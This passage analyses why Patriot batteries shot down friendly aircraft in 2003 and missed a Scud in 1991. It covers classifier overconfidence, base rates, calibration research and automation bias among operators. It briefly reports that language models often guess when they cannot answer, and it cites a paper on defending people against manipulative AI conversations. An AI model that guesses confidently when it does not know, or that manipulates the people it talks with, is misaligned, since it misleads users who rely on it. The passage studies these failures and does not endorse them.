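The two accounts agree that people at more than one level believed a ballistic missile was incoming, and that an order from the control centre set off the launch. The Washington Post describes it as an order to launch two missiles. But in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command is quoted as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors followed, which is close to Hawley's version. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not describe the violation.

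Riggs also supports Hawley on this point. His sources described an order to bring Echo Battery's launchers up to "operate", which "cocked the gun" and led to an automated launch of two missiles.

Accounts differ on whether the centre's staff intended to fire. Central Command wrote that they had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they wanted to fire. Hawley insists that the tactical director wanted only to be ready. The public record does not contain the tactical director's own account. The outcome would have been the same either way, because a ready launcher fired by itself.

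### An aircraft or a phantom

It is still uncertain what the batteries were tracking. Central Command held that they mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, the battery fired at a phantom missile, and the interceptor, a PAC-3 missile that steers itself into its target with its own seeker, looked for a ballistic missile but found White's aircraft instead. But in 2007 Hawley had written that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile", which matches Central Command's account. He does not explain the change. He may have learned more in the meantime, or the earlier wording may have been a simplification.

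Some of Riggs's evidence suggests that the system misclassified a real aircraft. His sources said that another unit's screen also showed the jet flying with White's, first as an unknown target and then as a ballistic missile. The system misreading real aircraft would explain why both jets appeared as missiles more easily than false tracks that happened to appear beside each one. But Riggs also describes false tracks that did not correspond to any aircraft, so the system could make either mistake. His unnamed sources are not always consistent. They said the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but elsewhere in the same report he says both lost aircraft appeared as ballistic missiles. The RAF Board found that the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

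Better records might have settled the question. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night, and soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The classified reports may contain other data, but the published accounts are not enough to choose confidently between the two explanations.

Which check could have helped depends on whether the track was White's jet or a phantom. Operators could call up a track's detailed data, including its speed. If the track was the jet, a speed far below a ballistic missile's might have exposed the mistake, but a phantom's recorded speed might have been as false as its label. None of these accounts mentions an IFF query. A reply from White's transponder could have corrected the classification of a real aircraft, but a phantom would have had no transponder to reply.

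### The last chance to save White

The clearest opportunity came before the order to ready the launchers. The tactical director knew that batteries were reporting a ballistic missile. By Riggs's account, the control centre's screen also showed it, along with a second target that the system could not identify. Echo Battery's screen put the impact point at the battery's own position and showed several batteries tracking the object. Friendly aircraft were also visible in the area. Checking the track's speed might have revealed the mistake, but the missiles launched before anyone could do so. If Hawley is right, the tactical director also did not have in mind that readying a launcher would fire it, which was the most important fact.

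Echo Battery's crew could in principle have refused the order or blocked the engagement at their console. They believed a missile was heading toward them, and no published account says whether they understood that complying would trigger a launch immediately.

The last chance to prevent the shootdown came after launch, when someone could have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board of inquiry found that there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley does not describe that evidence, and he regards the finding as hindsight bias. The short time available supports his view. White radioed that he saw the missiles and turned to avoid them. According to NBC News, Navy officials told his father that the missiles destroyed the plane less than 10 seconds later. His father told CBS News that it was probably within four seconds. An operator would have had about that long to realise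 the mistake and abort, while apparently under attack. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Riggs's sources said that their screens showed the supposed incoming missile destroyed, and that they were euphoric.

White's companion survived because the officers of another battery waited to examine the flight data more closely. Alpha Battery was about 100 miles to the south when its screen began to show the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Riggs reports that it received orders to launch. Alpha was further from the front and had more time. If the story is accurate, it is the best evidence from that night that a person with a few extra seconds and a second source of information could stop the error, even against an order.

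Riggs adds that the next day, while Echo Battery was out of contact with its control centre, its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire in that situation, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. His sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers' authority to fire seems to conflict with Hawley's report that the Air Force took away all engagement authority after White's death, unless the order had not yet reached the battery. Trench Art describes the new restriction more narrowly, as a ban on leaving launchers in fully automatic modes.

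### A reprimand, or no action

Accounts of the consequences also conflict. Hawley writes that the Army board recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. He thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone.

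Both statements could be true if a more senior commander rejected the board's recommendation of a reprimand. This is only a guess, because no source here reports what happened to the recommendation. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary, partly because its commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings. The spokeswoman did not know how that review had ended.

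The Army board, as Hawley describes it, blamed the tactical director for what he failed to do after the launch, while Central Command criticised how soldiers had brought the battery to launch status before it. If the standby arrangement meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, Central Command's criticism is closer to the cause, though whoever devised the arrangement then shares the responsibility.

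In the Tornado case, Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, lists training problems and poor interoperability as possible contributors to the friendly fire incidents. Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished for his son's death and told The Washington Post that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

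## Why classifiers give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. In a rule-based classifier, people write the conditions for each category in advance, whereas a learned classifier derives them from labelled examples. According to the Ministry of Defence's description, Patriot's software in 2003 was rule-based. Current research on recognising objects in radar, infrared and aerial images mostly uses learned classifiers. Both kinds can give a definite label to an input nobody planned for, but for different reasons.

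### Rules that cover too much

A rule that covers very different members of a category usually covers things outside it too. Suppose an enemy has two anti-radiation missiles. One flies at 250 to 350 metres a second and stays below 1,000 metres, while the other flies at 600 to 900 metres a second at heights up to 12,000 metres. A single rule for both might accept anything flying at 250 to 900 metres a second at heights up to 12,000 metres. A jet descending through 5,500 metres at 260 metres a second satisfies this rule, although neither missile flies that slowly at that height. I invented these numbers because the real criteria are secret. But the 2003 criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and each added type could only make the category larger.

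Patriot's software apparently classified a subsonic aircraft, a Tornado, as a supersonic missile. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, pointed out that HARM, the American anti-radiation missile, flies at about 2,000 feet a second and a Tornado at a little over 800. The software's criteria may also have covered slower missiles, or the speed measurement may have been faulty. Postol inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder was not running. If so, there may be no data to show which explanation is right.

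An object that barely meets a rule's conditions also gets the same symbol as one that meets them easily, so the symbol doesn't show how well the object fits. This kind of software has no direct test for unfamiliar objects. It treats an object as unfamiliar only if the object fails every rule, so each time someone loosens a rule, fewer objects count as unfamiliar. Tightening the rules carries a risk too, since criteria limited to weapons Iraq was known to own would have missed one it had bought secretly.

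The Army had some warning of the problem. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks, and that later software upgrades did not fully fix this.

### How often a missile label is right

How far a crew should trust a missile label depends on how many real missiles there are to find, as well as on the classifier. The Defense Science Board rounded the 2003 campaign's nine missile engagements and 41,000 coalition sorties to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The chance that a label is right follows from this ratio and two properties of the classifier:

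odds that a labelled object is a missile = (missiles ÷ friendly flights) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real missiles that get the label, and the false-alarm rate is the share of friendly flights that get it. Patriot's real rates are not public, so those in this table are illustrative. The table is based on assumed values of ten missiles, 40,000 friendly flights and a 99% detection rate.

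| False-alarm rate | Correct missile labels | False missile labels | Chance that a label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 40 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 4 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 96% |

The unrounded counts give slightly worse results, 18 per cent instead of 20 and 68 per cent instead of 71. For a label to be right 99 times in 100, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 400,000. Better detection would barely help because so few missiles are left to detect.

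The ratio was probably even worse for the anti-radiation missile label, which led Patriot to shoot down the Tornado and kill its crew. Iraq's aircraft were on the ground, so there may never have been an Iraqi anti-radiation missile in the air. If there wasn't, every such label was wrong, however good the classifier. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, only self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. The only task that required the software to tell missiles from jets therefore had few or no real targets.

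The loss rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per sortie or per engagement. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were fratricides. The per-sortie rate describes a pilot's risk on an average flight. A crew that sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, and the per-engagement rate is closer to that.

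Neither figure is precise. Many of the 41,000 sorties probably never came within range of a Patriot battery, and others passed several. With only 11 engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fratricide share runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 11 engagements also exclude false missile tracks that disappeared or that crews ignored, so probably more than 18 per cent of missile labels were wrong.

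### Silence as evidence

An anti-radiation missile never answers an IFF query, so the lack of a reply is some evidence that an object is a missile. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to answer. If one in 100 fails, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, so odds of 1 to 4,000 become 1 to 40. If one in five fails, silence multiplies the odds by only 5, to 1 to 800. In both cases a silent object is still much more likely to be friendly, unless other evidence suggests a missile.

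These failure rates are also illustrative, but the real rate was evidently high. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq. It had also done badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it.

Patriot's criteria for a missile included a missing reply, so a fault that stopped the Tornado from replying counted towards classifying it as a missile. The RAF inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The crew may also have counted the same fault twice, by treating the missile symbol and the unanswered query as separate evidence when the symbol depended partly on the missing reply. Sending more queries would not have helped, because a transponder without power cannot answer any of them.

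### When a second report adds little

On 2 April 2003, operators became more confident that a false missile was real as more batteries reported it. We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much such agreement should raise confidence, depending on whether the radars' errors are independent.

Suppose each radar mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, and a single missile label is right about 20 per cent of the time. If the radars err independently, a second label raises the chance of a real missile to 99.6 per cent. If they share software or suffer the same interference, so that half of the first radar's false missiles also appear on the second, the second label raises the chance to only 33 per cent, though the operators' screens would look the same in both cases.

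Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. *AVID* (2026), a set of paired visible-light and infrared images of tiny aerial targets, estimates an upper bound on each sensor's classification error under simulated damage. Heavy speckle noise raised this bound from 0.148 to 0.375 for visible light, but only from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. An infrared camera might therefore still identify a target that noise had hidden from the visible-light one. But simulated camera shake raised the bound to 0.224 for both. The test examined each sensor separately, so it does not show how often both would be wrong about the same target, which matters most when using one sensor to corroborate the other.

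### What softmax leaves out

Most learned image classifiers are neural networks. The network calculates a score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the score for class k, K is the number of classes, and e is about 2.718. The values of p always add up to one, because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. People usually call the largest p the classifier's confidence.

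Suppose a network classifies radar images as fighter, airliner or ballistic missile. A clear image of a missile gets scores of 0, 1 and 4, respectively. Softmax converts each score into a probability by dividing its exponential by the sum of all three. The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 54.6, which add up to 58.3, so the missile class receives 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 per cent. A frame of pure static, which matches none of the classes, gets scores of −9, −8 and −5. The lower scores hint that no class fits, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are unchanged, so it again gives the missile class 94 per cent.

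Classifiers can also give confident answers to meaningful inputs that are unfamiliar. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 other types. Among the unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave at least 90 per cent confidence, a standard confidence threshold accepted 86.9 per cent as known types. With an older image network, the figure was 48.4 per cent. The newer network was much better at recognising the known types, but it wrongly accepted a larger share of these high-confidence unknowns. The percentages do not cover unknown aircraft that received lower confidence.

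### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence rises as an input becomes less like anything in the training data.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs zero for a negative number and leaves a positive number unchanged. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear function within each one. As an input is multiplied by an increasingly large number, α, it eventually stays in one region, where each class score changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others then widens without limit, so the confidence that softmax assigns to that class approaches 100 per cent. With two classes and a gap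 of 0.5 × α, the confidence is 62 per cent when α is 1, 88 per cent when α is 4, and 99.3 per cent when α is 10.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network. It does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images as well. A network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object averaged 94.9 per cent confidence on real test photographs and 82.5 per cent on random noise. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 46.3 per cent on noise, so the effect varies a lot. But when the team scaled up noise until each network was almost certain, then forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still received more than 95 per cent confidence.

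Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. It cannot solve this problem, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit, only more slowly. Changing the network can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class, in effect "none of these", stops confidence in the original classes from growing in this way. The proof offers much less protection for less extreme inputs such as a descending Tornado, which resembles things a classifier for aircraft and missiles would have been trained on.

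### Calibration when conditions change

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

A classifier that is well calibrated in one set of conditions may be poorly calibrated in another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder using four sets of clear aerial and satellite images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clear images, average accuracy was 84 per cent, and calibration error was below 0.04 for both the specialised and the general-purpose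 encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15 per cent and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost all the calibration errors were towards overconfidence.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because nobody can identify a landscape hidden by cloud. But a calibrated classifier would have lowered its confidence as its accuracy fell. Lehmann and colleagues tried temperature scaling, fitted on clear images as developers normally do. Under moderate cloud, it barely changed the calibration error of encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers helped only partly. All five used the same encoder's output, so they could easily share its errors.

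Unlike images obscured by cloud, inputs from an unfamiliar variety of a familiar class can look normal. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studied such inputs. In its largest test, networks learned to sort photographs into 25 broad categories using 383 subtypes, then classified photographs from 3,872 subtypes absent from training. One standard network's accuracy fell from 91 to 61 per cent, while its average confidence fell only from 93 to 82 per cent.

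The same team then damaged familiar images with noise, blur and similar effects until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. Across four sets of images, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the damaged images and 9.9 on the new subtypes. In air defence, a new model of cruise missile would produce a clean radar return, without the visible damage that makes a classifier less confident. The experiment used everyday photographs, though, so the gap may differ for radar.

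### Radar and infrared tests

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 models of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right on 96.8 per cent of new images from those scenes, but on only 22.8 per cent of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

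Shaya then blacked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It identified the hidden vehicle correctly in 75.6 per cent of images from the training scenes, but in only 6.9 per cent of images from the new ones. Much of the network's apparent ability to recognise vehicles had come from the background. When the network was given only the vehicle, its accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing errors there.

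Another of Shaya's experiments looked at gaps in a reference library. The network trained on radar images of all 40 vehicles from a look-down angle of 15 degrees, but of only 30 of them from 60 degrees. In tests at 60 degrees, it identified those 30 vehicles correctly 68.6 per cent of the time. It was right about the other ten only 9 per cent of the time, and it labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30. Its average accuracy would have been higher than that 9 per cent, at 22.4 per cent, if it had trained on no 60-degree images at all. The network seems to have learned that anything seen from 60 degrees must be one of the 30. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores.

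Degraded inputs also cause detectors to miss objects, which leaves an operator with no detection to question. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on infrared images with simulated corruption. A detector fine-tuned for infrared scored 77.6 out of 100 on clean images, 28.1 with random noise and 7.9 with snow. These scores measure how well the detector finds objects, not how confident it is.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, still lists as future work a system that would warn of an unfamiliar target "rather than forcing incorrect outputs".

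A system that can decline to answer may not do so. Language models use softmax to choose each piece of text, but they can also write that they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often they guess instead. Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 67 per cent of its answers correct, but the three models that guess least are MiniCPM5-1B, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, which guess on 1, 12 and 13 per cent of the questions they cannot answer correctly.

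### The clock at Dhahran

Operators can doubt a false missile symbol because it appears on their screen, but some errors are hidden from them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud because of an error its crew could not see. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the software handled time.

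After the radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a "range gate", the region where the object should appear next. If the radar found the object inside the gate, the software confirmed it as a Scud. The software ignored everything outside the gate, including a real Scud if the gate was in the wrong place.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software had to multiply by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, much as one third has none in decimal. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the software had cut the number off after 23 binary digits, which made it too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The error grew for as long as the system ran:

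error after 100 hours = 360,000 seconds ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds

GAO gives the resulting shift in the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the shift was large enough for the system to lose a Scud, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target moving at 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still more than enough for the system to lose the missile.

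Skeel noticed that this cannot be the whole explanation, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times contain nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it. The errors stopped cancelling because programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles added a more accurate way to convert the time but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of 0.3433 seconds.

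The range gate was supposed to check the first detection, but it relied on the faulty time, so it rejected a real missile. The unfamiliar condition was how long the battery had been running, and the failure didn't require anything unusual about the Scud. Patriot's designers had expected the system to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2.

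Choosing semi-automatic mode would not have helped, because the software never offered the crew a target to approve. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have helped by resetting the clock to zero.

The Army knew part of this beforehand. On 11 February, its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other units did not run their systems for that long, and did not work out when the error would make Patriot useless. The office released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

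## Why the crews did not overrule the system

The crews in both 2003 shootdowns had a veto and did not use it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss after the war, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right moment, and Hawley led the resulting Patriot Vigilance project.

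### The Patriot Vigilance project

Vane wanted to know how the Army's air defence branch had reached a point where the incidents were, as Hawley puts it, "almost inevitable". He did not want another reconstruction of them. In October 2004, Hawley's team gave him a causal model that begins with the system's design, decades before the war.

The designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. One of the most important was catching misclassified tracks, a problem that operational tests had revealed. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but no test checked this assumption. Operator training and unit procedures didn't cover the errors either, so the crews were the last safeguard against a fault that nobody had explained to them.

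Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 then convinced its users that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley writes that the Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training. According to the Army briefing quoted by Government Executive, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also let some of the skills needed to track everything in the air "atrophy". A crew that has not been tracking friendly aircraft has little basis for overruling the system when it labels one a missile.

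The little training crews received consisted largely of drills. Units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine. They also assessed crews on that routine, so when crews performed it well, both they and their commanders believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion centre, the two places where someone could most easily have stopped a launch.

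Hawley's team worked backwards from two known disasters, which can make any shortcoming look like a cause. The model also doesn't explain why some crews held fire. Alpha Battery's officers, who waited and spared the second F/A-18, had presumably received the same training. But Hawley had described the main risks in a 1992 working paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Although Hawley is reporting praise of his own work, a warning written 11 years before the war is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

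### Attention, awareness and bias

A lack of vigilance, which Vane blamed, is one of several ways a supervisor can miss an error. Vigilance declines when attention to rare events weakens over time. An operator who loses situation awareness no longer knows what is in the airspace, what it means, or what is likely to happen next. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the checking the situation calls for, and it can affect even someone who is alert and watching the screen.

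Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied how well people noticed automation failures while also doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been constantly reliable were much worse at detecting failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. This complicates Vane's account, because it suggests that other work draws attention away from consistently reliable automation. A Patriot crew busy with radio calls could be at more risk than an idle one. But 20 minutes is much shorter than a 24-hour watch, so the experiment doesn't rule out boredom as a second cause.

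Both crews in 2003 noticed the missile symbol and reacted to it, so inattention explains little about their final decisions. Attention may have mattered more beforehand, when someone following the friendly jets might have seen the system relabel one as a missile.

Keeping people involved in a task may help them stay aware of the situation. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared levels of automation in a simulated flying task with weapons, and found that people responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release, which is roughly how Patriot's semi-automatic mode divides the work. The result supports leaving the release to a person. But response time is only an indirect sign of awareness,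 and a pilot who responds quickly might still fire at a target the computer has misidentified.

The best-known experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The experimenters told both groups that the instruments were 100 per cent reliable, so students with the aid could check it against the instruments. The aid was right most of the time, but the students without it performed better.

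An aid can also cause errors even when it improves accuracy overall. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment with an aid that was about 88 per cent reliable. People who had it responded correctly 88.67 per cent of the time, compared with 83.68 per cent for people without it. But the aid also led people to miss problems that it failed to report. Their accuracy almost exactly matched the aid's, as it would have if they had simply followed it. If they had accepted all its correct advice and caught half its mistakes, they would have scored about 94 per cent.

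Hawley considers automation bias a major cause of the shootdowns, but this seems to fit the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. Automation bias means neglecting an available check, such as the instruments that the students knew to be right. The operators who shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April could have checked the track's speed if they had had time, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had so little evidence besides the label that even an unbiased operator might have believed it.

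### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Some researchers believe that automation involves a trade-off, in which each increase improves routine performance but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to trees, since taller ones fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

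A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared the degree of automation with performance using rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and show how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. The average correlation was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34, based on nine experiments, when it broke down and people had to take over. The harm was greatest, with a correlation of −0.90, where software went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as Patriot's automatic mode does. However, the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis.

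Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and their situation awareness improved.

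Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this test had never failed. It guided the crews through a procedure while a valve in the simulated plant failed to close, and working software may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also thought that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal an effect. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which plant measurements were important, while an operator in an emergency needs to know their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

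The first of these objections matters most for Patriot, whose crews had to notice that the software was wrong. The breakdowns in the meta-analysis are not a close match either. An operator who takes over from automation that has stopped working at least knows that something has happened, whereas a system showing a false missile symbol appears to be working. The case for less automation in Patriot is therefore plausible, but these experiments cannot show how much difference it would make to a trained crew.

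### Cadets and AI advice

A more recent experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested future officers on a task closer to a Patriot operator's. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After answering, most received advice from what the experimenters described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

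On the easier images, where participants could check the advice for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

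Military education may account for the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot show that it does. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. The public were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but it could also reflect how cadets are selected or the three years between the two surveys.

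The cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), and attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. An army that judged its crews by a trust questionnaire could therefore miss a twofold difference in errors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate the distrust. Each cadet saw five easier images, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Keeping a correct answer that the AI has confirmed should not count as rejecting its advice.

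The cadets also had one advantage over a Patriot crew. They formed their own opinion before seeing the machine's answer, whereas a Patriot crew sees the label on the screen first.

### Which remedies reduce errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. Better training might still make the error less frequent among crews, as the cadets also made it less often but did not stop making it.

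Hawley recommends training on "tough cases" that force crews to learn when the system is unreliable. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation more effectively when its reliability varied, which gives this recommendation some indirect support. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught trainees to query the system about its classifications. Hawley gives no error rates for crews trained with and without these cases, and he reports that similar incidents still happened in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

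Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative AI conversations, summarises several earlier tests. In some, explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations even when these were wrong. Across five other studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A Patriot screen would meet that condition if it showed a track's speed beside the normal speed of the missile it was supposed to be, but not if it showed a page of classification rules.

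Explanations are one form of transparency, which also includes showing the raw data behind a recommendation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis in which transparency made people working with automation much more accurate and also faster, but more dependent on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* finds that transparency usually helps people tell good advice from bad, but that in some studies it did not help or only made them agree with the advice more often. Transparency can therefore reduce errors on average and still do harm in the rare case where the software presents a wrong answer with high confidence.

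Another option is to display how confident the system is. The nearest evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the tested advisers and 4.6 per cent with the others, while the public hardly distinguished between them. The description changed how much cadets relied on advice, but Kahn and colleagues do not report whether it made them more accurate. The displayed confidence might also be misleadingly high when an input is unlike the system's training data.

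Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, by delaying the advice or requiring them to commit to their own judgement first. *AI Watchdog* reports that such "cognitive forcing" has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed in an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A Patriot version might show an operator a track's speed, height and path and ask for a classification before revealing the software's. That could work for a suspected aircraft several minutes away, but hardly for a ballistic missile. A delay that gave the operator no new information would help only if the software corrected itself in the meantime, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

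A second reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the review of complacency and bias found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. On 2 April, the battalion centre was in effect a second reviewer, and it agreed with the battery. A reviewer with a separate source of evidence, such as a controller who knows where the friendly aircraft are, is more likely to catch the error.

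Threatening operators with blame doesn't seem to help much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-style "glass cockpit" crews, who fly with computer displays, and found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared, so operators' accounts of what was on their screens may mislead investigators.

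### Too much trust and too little

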